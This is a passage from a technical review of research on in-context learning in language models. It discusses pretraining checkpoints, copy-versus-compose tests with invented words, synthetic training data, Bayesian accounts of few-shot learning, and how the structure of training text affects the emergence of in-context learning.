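Models with at least 410 million parameters completed repeated sequences almost perfectly, which rules out memorisation. But they did worse when the sequences consisted of rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues used a token's number in the tokenizer as a rough guide to its frequency, since common tokens tend to get low numbers. In the 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy correlated with token number at −0.76. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, and reject Olsson and colleagues'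 claim that models complete such patterns whatever the tokens are.

The second part of that conclusion is less certain than the first. A model trains on few examples of rare tokens and may represent them poorly, so even a fully general copying mechanism could fail on them.

In Pythia, the ability to complete repeated sequences appeared abruptly, between training steps 512 and 1,000, or roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens. It came first for common tokens, and the gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed until it levelled off after about 20,000 steps. Among harder tasks, translating single words from examples improved gradually over much of training, while accuracy fluctuated on a task that swaps the capitals of two countries and asks for one of them. Whether in-context learning seems to emerge suddenly therefore depends on the task and on the spacing of checkpoints, since Pythia has none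 between steps 512 and 1,000.

Niu and colleagues also argue that more training is unlikely to remove the gap between easy and hard versions of a task. Their own results for sequences with inserted tokens count against this, because a smaller Llama model trained on far more text scored 23 points higher than the largest Pythia. Their results for the second of four words fit their view better.

### A test that separates copying from composing

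Checkpoints alone can't show which training text produced an ability. Yang and colleagues followed models through pretraining and then changed the training data for two of them. They first needed a test that could show whether a model had copied from a similar example in the prompt or worked out the rule, because both methods often produce the same answer in an ordinary few-shot test.

Their prompts describe a small invented language. A shortened prompt of this kind might read:

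```
small tob = tob-ka
big fim = fim-ri
one lup = lup-mo
many gan = gan-esh
small one dit = dit-ka-mo
small many hov = hov-ka-esh
big one sep = sep-ri-mo
big many wug =
```

The ending "-ri" means big and "-esh" means many, so the correct answer is "wug-ri-esh". The prompt never shows "big" and "many" together. A model that copies both endings from the closest example, "big one", will answer "wug-ri-mo". The actual prompts give two lines of each kind in shuffled order, with new words and endings each time, so the model can't rely on endings memorised in training.

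The main measure compares the probabilities of these two answers:

```
P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))
```

If a model assigns 9% probability to "wug-ri-mo" and 3% to "wug-ri-esh", P(copy) is 9/12, or 0.75. P(copy) excludes all other continuations, so a model can have a low P(copy) and still rarely write the correct word. Yang and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the correct answer ranked first among the four possible pairs of endings, where chance is 25%, and how often the model wrote it without being given any candidates.

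Of the 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three were in between. Five of them show the range:

| Model | P(copy) | Correct answer ranks first | Model writes correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

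Size alone does not determine whether a model copies or composes, since Pythia-12B copies and Qwen3-1.7B, a seventh of its size, composes. Size does seem to help within the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. The amount of training text may also matter, because Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens. It can't be the only cause, since OLMoE still preferred the copied answer after 5 trillion tokens.

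Yang and colleagues also examined which part of the prompt controlled the answer by blocking the model's attention from the position where it answers to selected words, without deleting those words. In Pythia-2.8B, the copied answer was typically about 8 times as probable as the correct one, but blocking the copied ending in the closest example ("-mo" in the prompt above) made the correct answer about 13 times as probable as the copied one. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the requested value ("many") had the larger effect and made the copied answer more probable than the correct one.

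The question did affect the Pythia models' answers. Replacing a model's internal representation of the requested value with one for the other value often made it switch to the matching form if the prompt already contained that combination, but almost never if it had to build a new one.

### The order of events in OLMo-2-7B

OLMo-2-7B has many public checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues could work out when the model reached each step towards the correct answer. The dates come from curves fitted to the results, except for the range, which lies between two checkpoints.

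| Training tokens | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Repeats the new word |
| 76 billion | Usually gives the right ending for the first feature alone |
| 224 billion | Writes combinations shown in the prompt half the time |
| 338 billion | Usually gives the right ending for the second feature alone |
| 336 to 630 billion | The requested value starts to affect the answer more than the closest ending does |
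| About 1.5 trillion | Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | Writes the missing combination on 15% of prompts |

On a second set of prompts, accuracy passed chance at 1.8 trillion tokens, compared with 1.5 trillion on the first. In both cases, for roughly a trillion tokens of training, the model responded mainly to the right part of the prompt but still failed the test. A study that recorded only accuracy would miss this earlier change in what the model responds to.

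The order is less certain in other models. Seven of 17 training runs ended with accuracy above chance, and in all seven the requested value had gained control, at least briefly, by the first checkpoint where accuracy was above chance. None of the other ten runs made a lasting shift. But only three runs met all six of Yang and colleagues' criteria for the full sequence, and two of those came from the same developer, Ai2. When Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with arbitrary codes, OLMo-2-7B's shift in control and rise in accuracy happened at about the same time, so the long delay may be partly specific to made-up words with endings.

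### Adding synthetic documents

For the main intervention, Yang and colleagues took a SmolLM2-1.7B checkpoint from 2.1 trillion tokens into pretraining and trained it on another billion. In one run, they replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents containing definitions of a set of endings, followed by prompts for combinations of them. The documents had the same general form as the test but used different words, endings and templates. The comparison run used only ordinary text.

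After plain continuation, P(copy) was about 0.84 and the model wrote the correct answer on 1.3% of prompts. After training with the synthetic documents, P(copy) was 0.006 and the model wrote the correct answer on 99.4% of prompts. It already wrote the correct answer on 56% of prompts by the first checkpoint, after 50 million tokens, of which only about 1.5 million were synthetic text. Its loss on ordinary text barely changed.

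Three other runs used natural passages that define a term and later use it, and one of them also put a dictionary-style entry before each passage. None of these runs changed the model's behaviour compared with plain continuation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model must practise answering questions that depend on definitions, not just see the definitions.

The result for natural passages may partly reflect the small dose of about 30 million tokens, since OLMo-2-7B learned to compose from its regular pretraining data over trillions of tokens. The synthetic documents were enough to teach the skill, but the experiment doesn't identify which text in the regular data taught it to OLMo-2-7B. A direct test would resume training OLMo-2-7B from 336 billion tokens, just before control shifted, and remove one kind of text at a time to see whether the shift comes later.

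Experiments on the smaller SmolLM2-360M compared two versions of the synthetic documents. In the first, the documents asked for combinations that they had not shown. In the second, every requested combination had already appeared with a different word. Both versions worked about equally well. The model wrote the correct answer on 71% and 84% of prompts in two runs of the first version, and on 65% and 77% in two runs of the second. It was enough for the model to practise looking up temporary meanings and applying them to a new word, without also practising building unseen combinations.

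Yang and colleagues tried to discourage copying by penalizing the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer whenever they attended to the closest ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about 0.3 to below 0.01, but the model still never wrote the correct answer.

### Exercises made from real documents

Yang and colleagues then tried training material with more varied content. They had a language model rewrite passages from real documents as short exercises, each with a definition of a label, term or rule and a question that depends on it. One exercise labels sentences from a text about climate data with invented words such as "VENTRIX", and the task is to label a new sentence. Another swaps the names of three US states, and the task is to give California's new name.

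They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original documents. Both models then classified text from datasets not used in the exercises, with made-up words as labels. The model trained on the exercises was more accurate by 17.6 points on TREC (questions sorted by type), and by 17.2 on DBpedia and 3.7 on Yahoo (both topic datasets). It was also more accurate on all three when the prompt swapped the meanings of familiar labels. Learning made-up labels and learning swapped labels are both on the checklist for testbeds, so this is the paper's most relevant result for few-shot prompting.

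The exercises had no effect on the made-up-word task. The model still favored copying and almost never wrote the correct combination. The synthetic documents, by contrast, brought performance on the word task close to perfect, but when the prompt swapped label meanings, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on film reviews and 1.5 on news topics.

Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that training transfers only to tasks that use the prompt in the way the model practiced. If in-context learning were a single ability, either kind of training should have improved both tasks. Results from larger models support this conclusion. LoRA training on the synthetic documents raised five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to between 91% and 100% on the word task, but did not reliably help on other tests of composition. On one of these tests, turning commands into sequences of actions, OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22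 points.

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether the models learned to use the prompt or just learned a format. Training SmolLM2-360M on endings also improved its results on versions of the task with codes and with real Southern Quechua endings, which suggests that it learned more than a format. But some of the exercises consist of labelled passages followed by an unlabelled one, which is almost exactly the format of the classification test. The exercises also slightly lowered scores on some reasoning tests that supply the necessary facts in the prompt, so the benefit did not extend to every task that requires close reading of the prompt.

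### Costs and weak points

Interventions that resemble the test can easily produce large effects, but these are hard to interpret. Prompts in real use take many forms, and a model that learns one form from 1.5 million tokens may not be learning it the way pretrained models do. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the word task. Accuracy rose and control shifted within the first 20 steps, with no long delay between them. In SmolLM2-1.7B, both changes had also happened by the first checkpoint. The interventions reproduced the final behaviour of models that compose, but not the slow sequence seen in OLMo-2-7B.

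The SmolLM2 experiments don't fully follow the recipe that Nadkarni and colleagues set out, because they used a public approximation of the original corpus. The comparison with plain continuation is still fair, since both runs used the same substitute, but it can't show what would have happened if the original run had continued with one change. Pythia and OLMo allow that stricter experiment because their data and its order are public.

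Few studies repeat their runs often enough. Nadkarni and colleagues found that reruns from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, gave different results, which they attribute to how training is spread across processors. In their multiple-choice experiments, the standard deviation across three such reruns was as high as 4.9 points. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) warns that even four random seeds give little statistical power, because in-context abilities emerge at such different times in different runs.

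Yang and colleagues made two runs per condition with SmolLM2-360M and appear to have made one with SmolLM2-1.7B. They lacked the computing power to repeat the test with already-shown combinations on the larger model. Random variation could hardly explain a rise from 1.3% to 99.4%, but it could account for much of the 3.7-point gain on Yahoo.

Their experiments together took about 320 hours on a single high-end graphics card, so more repeats should be feasible at these sizes. Longer interventions, or ones that start early in training, take much more compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk suggest spreading that compute over several experiments by running them in one training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments at once, which together changed 1.8% of the data, and replicated five earlier results. They also used short runs of continued pretraining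 to check beforehand whether the experiments would interfere with one another, and found very little interference.

Most of those experiments concerned separate things, such as particular facts or memorised strings. Two changes aimed at in-context learning could interfere more, since both might affect the same attention heads. Yang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because the exercises left the word task unchanged. However, Yang and colleagues did not train one model on both kinds of material.

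## Do models select a known task or learn a new one from the prompt?

Researchers disagree about how far real models go beyond task recognition, and the value of some testbeds depends on the answer. In GINC, which uses a mixture of HMMs, a model only has to identify the right HMM. This captures the essential part of few-shot learning if real models only select among tasks from pretraining, but misses it if they learn new mappings from the prompt.

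The two views differ most clearly on tasks absent from training. In the formula of Xie and colleagues, a task with zero prior probability keeps zero weight no matter how many examples the prompt contains, as *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) also points out. A model that selects among known tasks can then only use the ones that fit the examples best.

Suppose a model has been trained on two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. The prompt lists flips of a third kind, which lands heads 60% of the time. The 80% coin fits these flips better than the 20% coin, so if the model selects between the coins it was trained on, its predicted probability of heads approaches 80% as the prompt gets longer. If it learns the new coin from the flips, its prediction approaches 60%. In both cases it predicts heads as the more likely outcome, so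 measuring only accuracy would not distinguish them.

The views are harder to tell apart when a model has been trained on many tasks. A model trained on coins of every bias, which infers the current coin's bias from the prompt, will also end up near 60%. Formally, it is selecting a known task, but it behaves like a model learning a new one. The useful question is therefore how wide a range of tasks a model can infer from its prompt, and whether that range includes tasks it was not trained on.

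### A guarantee for tasks in the mixture

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) extend Xie and colleagues' result to imperfect pretraining, a finite number of examples and almost any mixture of tasks. They prove that the required number of examples grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

In Wies and colleagues' proof, as in Xie and colleagues', the wrong tasks lose weight exponentially fast as examples accumulate. The proof assumes that text before and after a line break is nearly independent within a task, that every task gives every token at least some minimum probability c, and that no task is too rare in pretraining. The result still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the inputs can identify the task. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that random labels have only a small effect. Wies and colleagues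 conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

That conclusion follows partly from the set-up. The theorem covers only tasks in the pretraining mixture, so the model has no new task to learn. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the mixture as an open question.

The theorem also excludes known tasks that have the same inputs and differ only in a one-token label. It requires an average example to favour the right task over any other by a factor of more than 1/c. No task gives any label a probability below c, so one example can never favour one of these tasks over another by that much. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when a model must work out from the prompt whether "foo" means positive or negative, which is the case where learning and recognition differ most.

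### Predicting freshly drawn HMMs

Models trained on GINC's five concepts failed on prompts from new concepts, as the selection view predicts. But large pretrained models can predict HMMs that were almost certainly not in their training data. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, generated new HMMs, wrote their output as strings of letters, and had Qwen and Llama models predict the next letter without further training.

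They tested 234 settings, which varied in the number of hidden states and symbols (from 2 to 64 of each), how random the process was, and how slowly the influence of its earlier states faded. For each setting, they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols. They compared language models with a predictor that is given the HMM's true probabilities and uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely sequence of hidden states. They counted a language model as converged when its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of this predictor's and at least 95% as high.

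The models converged reliably when the process was not too random and its earlier states soon stopped affecting later ones. In a representative setting with eight states and eight symbols, Qwen2.5-7B did better than both simple counts of symbol pairs and Baum–Welch, the standard algorithm for fitting an HMM, even though Baum–Welch was given the correct number of states. Results on real data were mixed. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, a language model predicted 86.2% of the left-or-right choices of seven mice, while a model that neuroscientists had designed for the task averaged 82.2%. On a harder task, in which rats had to track drifting rewards, a longer prompt barely helped and a specialised model did much better.

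Dai and colleagues report two main exceptions among the synthetic processes. When the hidden states moved almost at random, Qwen2.5-7B was still less accurate than the Viterbi predictor after 2,048 symbols, though the Viterbi predictor itself was barely better than guessing. A gap also remained for some processes in which the influence of past states faded slowly. The smallest models were somewhat less accurate than the others.

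The Viterbi predictor's accuracy can be lower than the best possible accuracy, though Dai and colleagues call it the theoretical optimum. The predictor uses only the final state of the single most likely path, whereas the best possible prediction averages over all the states. Suppose the most likely path ends in a state that has a 40% probability and always emits "A" next, while two other states have 30% each and always emit "B". The Viterbi predictor predicts "A" and is right 40% of the time, but "B" would be right 60% of the time. The difference should be small when the observed symbols nearly determine the hidden state.

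The models also succeeded most reliably where the hidden states mattered least. Dai and colleagues found that when a process's past quickly stops affecting its future, a predictor given the true probabilities but only the latest symbol does almost as well as one given the whole sequence. Qwen beat a pair count, so it must have done more than count pairs, but its success is weak evidence that it inferred the hidden structure.

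The experiment differs from the GINC test in several ways:

| | GINC's unseen concepts | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Documents from five HMMs | Ordinary language model pretraining |
| Prompt | Up to 64 short examples, each restarting after a delimiter | One unbroken sequence of up to 2,048 symbols |
| Role of the symbols | Each tied to the same hidden states throughout training | Letters with no fixed role in any HMM |
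| Correct answer | The most probable next token | The symbol that actually came next |

These differences make the two results compatible. A GINC model only needed to tell five concepts apart, whereas a model trained on varied text gains more from following the patterns in the current document. Park and colleagues' small transformers predicted new Markov chains well once they were trained on more than 64 chains, which suggests that GINC's failure may be due to its small number of concepts rather than its use of HMMs.

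Dai and colleagues' results count against the idea that large models choose from a short list of memorised processes. They are weaker evidence about few-shot prompting, because the prompts were unbroken sequences with no demonstrations. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by swapping the prompts, giving GINC-trained models one long sequence from an unseen concept and Qwen short delimited examples from a new HMM.

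### Changing the answers or changing the questions

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested the two views on ordinary text classification and proposed a third. Under their structured task hypothesis, a model uses the demonstrations to choose known tasks and apply them in sequence, so it may combine them in a new way. They credit the theoretical basis to Hahn and Goyal, whose generated documents also combined known operations.

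The first experiment kept the inputs of three datasets and replaced each label with an unrelated token. Such a task is very unlikely to have occurred in pretraining, so a model that only selects among whole tasks should do no better than chance. With 32 demonstrations, LLaMA2-70B averaged above 80% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Even the 7-billion-parameter version was well above chance.

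Next, Li and colleagues kept the labels and applied a fixed transformation to the inputs, including template words such as "Review". LLaMA2-70B scored at or below chance, even when the demonstrations filled its context window. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, scored about 50% when trained on the same demonstrations, compared with 41% for guessing. They take this as evidence against a general learning algorithm, which should handle altered inputs about as well as altered labels.

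The task with altered inputs is harder, however, because the model has to learn a new vocabulary from 32 examples. When only the labels are altered, the review is still ordinary text, and the model only has to learn what two to four new tokens mean. Logistic regression beat guessing by only nine points on the altered inputs, so there was little to learn from so few examples. The result rules out a learner that matches logistic regression on every kind of data, but a model could still be good at learning new rules about familiar text.

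Another experiment compared LLaMA2-70B with linear regression trained by gradient descent, because some theorists have argued that transformers do this kind of training internally. The task was to map each label name to a random token. The correct pair always appeared in the prompt, so the model only had to look it up. Linear regression was almost perfect on every dataset, while LLaMA2-70B scored about 93% on the sentiment datasets, 94% on news topics and 60% on DBpedia, which has many more labels.

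Li and colleagues also found no correlation between LLaMA's scores and those of regression across 500 random mappings on DBpedia. This adds little, because regression averaged 99.9% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which left almost no variation to correlate with LLaMA's scores. LLaMA's low score is more informative, since a model running regression on these pairs should not have made so many errors.

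For the composition hypothesis, they relied on three findings:

- Across the 500 mappings, LLaMA's score on the mapping alone correlated with its score on the full task with altered labels, at between 0.34 and 0.42.
- Familiar kinds of mapping were easier. On DBpedia, LLaMA scored 95.8% when each label mapped to a synonym and 84.5% when it mapped to an antonym.
- Chains of synonyms can produce pairs that look arbitrary, such as "positive" to "tang". LLaMA learned such mappings too, though its scores generally fell as the chains grew longer.

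These findings fit composition, but they also fit a model that learns new mappings, some more easily than others. If some output tokens are hard for LLaMA to associate with a label, it will do worse both on the mapping alone and on the full task. The model also may not be following the chain of synonyms, since it could have learned the final pair directly from the prompt. If long enough chains can connect almost any two words, almost any mapping counts as a composition, and the hypothesis no longer predicts which tasks a model should fail. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formal account is incomplete and that they tested only one model family.

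I think their experiments rule out selection among complete tasks, at least for LLaMA2. They don't show whether the model learned the new label mapping or assembled it from parts it already knew. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* applies the idea of assembly from known parts to language model agents, interpreting a long task that never occurred in pretraining as a series of subtasks that did.

A model may also learn something new from the prompt but struggle to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that openly released models can internally encode new meanings defined in the prompt, yet have trouble using them for prediction and other simple tasks. A low score on a new task therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the prompt.

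### A formula for the learning curve

Arora and colleagues approached the question from the shape of the curve that links the number of examples to the probability of the right answer. If a model updates its beliefs about a fixed set of tasks by Bayes' rule, that curve should follow a particular formula. Their Bayesian scaling law is

```
p(n) = [ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(Kn+1)]
       / [ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(Kn)]
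```

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt and p(n) is the expected probability of the next correct answer. P⁺ is the probability of the right task's examples under that task, and P⁻ is their probability under the other tasks. ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior weights of the right task and the other tasks. K measures how much information the model gets from each example. The derivation assumes that every example is equally informative.

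When P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2, ρ⁺ = 0.1, ρ⁻ = 0.9 and K = 1, the probability of the right answer is 26% with no examples, 38% with one, 58% with two, 73% with three and 78% with four, and then levels off at 80%. With K = 2, one example has the same effect as two examples with K = 1, so the probability is 58% after the first.

Arora and colleagues compared this law with three others that have no Bayesian justification: a power law, a bounded power law, and a logistic curve. They measured each law's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. For the models trained on GINC, they fitted each law once to the whole curve and once to only the first 5%, to see how well it predicted the rest. For real models, the table gives the average error of fits to the curves of seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

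| Law | GINC, whole curve | GINC, predicting the last 95% | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

When fitted to part of the curve on GINC, the Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest, but it had no advantage when fitted to the whole curve. On real models, the logistic curve had the lowest average error, but most differences were not statistically significant. All four laws fitted real models much worse than GINC models.

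Arora and colleagues also used GINC to check whether the fitted terms made sense. The five HMMs were equally common in training, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, though noisy. K generally rose with the length of the examples, as expected if longer examples carry more evidence. In separate experiments, they used the law to study how safety training changes a model's behaviour. They found signs that this training makes unwanted behaviour less likely at first but doesn't remove the model's ability to pick it up again from examples.

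A good fit to the formula above can't show that a model uses Bayes' rule. The formula is a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻, and the weight on P⁺ follows an S-shaped curve as n increases. A model that learned a new task slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off would produce a similar curve, and the fit would still return values for ρ⁺, P⁺ and K. Averaging over many prompts hides more of the mechanism, because sudden jumps at different points in different prompts can produce a smooth average.

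The law also assumes what supporters of the selection view need to prove. Under the law, P⁺ is constant, so the model is as good at the right task before the first example as after the hundredth, and the examples only increase the probability it assigns to that task. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but don't claim to have proved it, because the other laws fit equally well.

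### Testing the updates instead of the curve

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which Bayesian inference must have when the order of the data carries no information. They had a model generate further data and checked whether that data changed its predictions. On average it should not, because it contains no new information about the world.

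A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias sees three heads in four flips and assigns probability 2/3 to heads on the next flip. Suppose the Bayesian samples that flip from this prediction and treats the result as real data. A sampled head raises the probability of heads on the following flip to 5/7, and a sampled tail lowers it to 4/7. The average is (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3, as before. If a language model's average drifts to 75%, it has learned from data it generated itself, and its answer to a question depends on how much it generated beforehand.

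Falck and colleagues ran three checks. The first tests whether the average of the data the model generates drifts, and the second tests whether later generated data depend on earlier generated data in the way Bayesian inference requires. The third tests whether the model's uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as it receives more real data. They used coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution, and invented patient records that state in words whether each patient has a symptom and a disease. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

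Given 50 real coin flips, most models passed the first two checks when they generated 25 more; GPT-4 was the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian prediction in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. On the third check, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

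The failures on long sequences are the least convincing part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and in 63% of sequences of 100. A model that is nearly Bayesian at each step could therefore fail over a long sequence. Falck and colleagues make the same point and base their main conclusions on short sequences, where models still clearly failed on the numbers and patient records.

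A more basic problem is that the martingale property holds only when order doesn't matter. Xie and colleagues describe a model that does Bayesian inference about documents, where order does matter. Even an exact Bayesian predictor for GINC would fail the test, because in an HMM the next symbol and the one after it usually have different probabilities. Falck and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the claim that models treat the examples in a prompt as interchangeable, which was already doubtful because example order affects accuracy. It does not rule out Bayesian inference about the kind of document the prompt resembles.

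In *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) accept that transformers systematically violate the martingale property but defend the weaker claim that these models are Bayesian in expectation.

The martingale test can't show whether a model selects a known task or learns a new one. A model that estimates the bias of any coin from scratch can pass it, and a model that selects from a fixed list can fail it by updating incorrectly. The test and Arora and colleagues' law both concern how a model uses evidence, but selection and learning differ in which tasks the model can infer from that evidence.

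### An experiment that would separate the views

A decisive test needs tasks that were certainly absent from training, and it must measure probabilities as well as accuracy. GINC would allow both. A researcher could train copies of one transformer on 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 concepts, then give them all the same prompts from concepts that none had seen. The researcher could calculate what a perfect selector would predict if it knew only the training concepts, and could draw a very large number of new concepts to approximate the prediction of a learner that considers every concept the generator can produce. A model that selects a known task should stay close to the first prediction however long the prompt is, while a model that learns a new one should move towards the second.

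To test for composition, the researcher could also build the concepts from shared parts, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* did with its HMMs, and hold out two groups of concepts. The first would combine parts from training in new ways, and the second would use parts that never occurred in training. A model that composes known parts should succeed on the first group and fail on the second.

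This would settle what a model trained on GINC does, but real models might behave differently. Nobody can list all the tasks in a web corpus, so the best option is probably to resume training from a checkpoint. One run could add documents that teach two invented operations, always separately, and a matched run could add documents that teach only the first. Both models would then be prompted with demonstrations that apply one operation after the other. If models can learn a new operation from the prompt, both should succeed given enough demonstrations. Only the model trained on both operations should succeed if models can do no more than combine operations they already know.

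The second operation would have to be arbitrary enough that the model could not build it from anything else it knew. The demonstrations would also have to contain enough information to learn the operation, which the researcher could check by fitting a simple program to the same examples. Without that check, the researcher could not rule out that the model failed only because the prompt was too short, as may have happened in Li and colleagues' test with altered inputs.

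## Does few-shot learning need a large model or a certain kind of text?

Researchers also disagree about what a model needs before it can use demonstrations. Muckatira and colleagues found that their 165-million-parameter model, trained on simplified language, did no better when given up to four demonstrations, and suggested that it was too small. Another possible explanation is that its training text gave it little practice in using earlier examples to predict later ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that in-context learning emerges only in large enough models, originally those with around 100 billion parameters.

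### What each explanation predicts

If size is the obstacle, a larger model trained on the same simplified text should start to benefit from demonstrations, and a small model should not benefit whatever text it is trained on. If the text is the obstacle, a small model should benefit once its training text contains enough repeated patterns, and a larger model trained on the simplified text should still not benefit. Few-shot learning may also require both a larger model and text with enough repeated patterns.

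A comparison that changes size and text together can't separate these cases. Suppose demonstrations add nothing for a small model trained on simplified text and 15 points for a large model trained on web text. All three explanations fit those two results, and they differ only on the two combinations that nobody tested:

| | Only size matters | Only text matters | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
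| Small model, web text | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Large model, simplified text | 15 | 0 | 0 |

LittleLearner, with 5 billion parameters, comes closest to the bottom row, but it was also fine-tuned on maths problems, so it wasn't trained only on simplified text.

Most of the other evidence comes from changing the data while keeping the model's size fixed. With artificial data, that change alone can determine whether a model learns in context. The transformer that learned in context from GINC documents based on five concepts failed to do so when all the documents came from one concept. Among Cowsik and colleagues' small models, the self-play model could also infer from examples whether to return the maximum, minimum or sum of some numbers, while a model trained on the output of programs drawn from a fixed distribution showed little in-context learning.

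### Bursty data and rare classes

An unusual name may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) call data with such clusters bursty. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, they used images instead of words to test whether burstiness produces in-context learning.

The images came from Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its numerical label, then a ninth image whose label a 12-layer transformer had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In bursty sequences, the final character appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could instead copy the label from those examples. A second character also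 appeared three times, so that choosing the most frequent label would not work.

The test used two characters the model had never seen, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The model learned in context only if its training data were bursty and contained many rare characters. With 90% of the sequences bursty, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened the model's memory for trained labels. Each character then appeared less often, so the model had fewer chances to memorise its label, and looking it up in the sequence became more useful. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence.

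In most runs, the model either memorised labels or learned from the context, but not both. It did both when character frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, as word frequencies do in many languages. In those runs, the model memorised the most common characters and could still learn new ones in context.

Chan and colleagues also tried recurrent networks with the same number of parameters, and these never beat chance. But on GINC, an LSTM beat the transformers, so the effect of architecture also depends on the data.

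These results suggest that simplifying a corpus could weaken in-context learning, since limiting it to 1,500 basic words removes most of the rare words that make the context worth using. The evidence is indirect, however, because the training loss in Chan and colleagues' experiment counted only the final label, and the bursty training sequences looked much like the test sequences.

### Removing patterns from real text

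In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test on web text. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template. One of their example passages contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". The pair resembles two demonstrations of one small task, though the passage isn't a list of examples.

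To find such pairs, they took a trained GPT-2, updated its weights once on earlier phrases and measured how much this helped it predict the end of a later one:

```
strength = log p(later token, after the update)
         − log p(later token, before the update)
```

If the update raises the token's probability from 10% to 12%, the strength is log(1.2), or 0.18. In the strongest 5 to 20% of pairs, they then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token. Four sizes of GPT-2 continued pretraining on the damaged text. Comparison copies trained on text with the same number of random replacements in random places.

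The test had nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in points above guessing.

| GPT-2 size | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| 345 million | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Both model size and the kind of training text affected accuracy. Accuracy rose with size in both columns up to 744 million parameters, but the largest model trained on damaged text did worse than a model about a fifth of its size trained on the comparison text. Averaged over the four sizes, damaging parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51.1% relative to clean text, compared with 1.5% for random replacements. The damage barely affected the models' performance after fine-tuning on 128 examples of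 each task, so they had mainly lost the ability to work out the task from the prompt.

The smallest model is the most relevant to the question of simplified language, because it has fewer parameters than Muckatira and colleagues' model yet learned from demonstrations after training on ordinary web text. Small size alone does not rule out few-shot learning, at least on easy tasks with dozens of examples. Muckatira and colleagues used harder questions and at most four demonstrations, so the two results don't conflict.

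The larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy. Size might make up for poorer text, but Chen and colleagues also trained the two larger models with a learning rate a third as high, so those models may just have changed less.

A more serious problem is that all the models had already been trained on intact text. In the damaged text, patterns that seemed about to repeat often ended in a random token instead, which could have trained the models to rely less on patterns. Random replacements elsewhere don't control for this. The experiment shows that further training on damaged text can destroy few-shot ability, but it is weaker evidence that a new model trained without parallel structures would never develop it.

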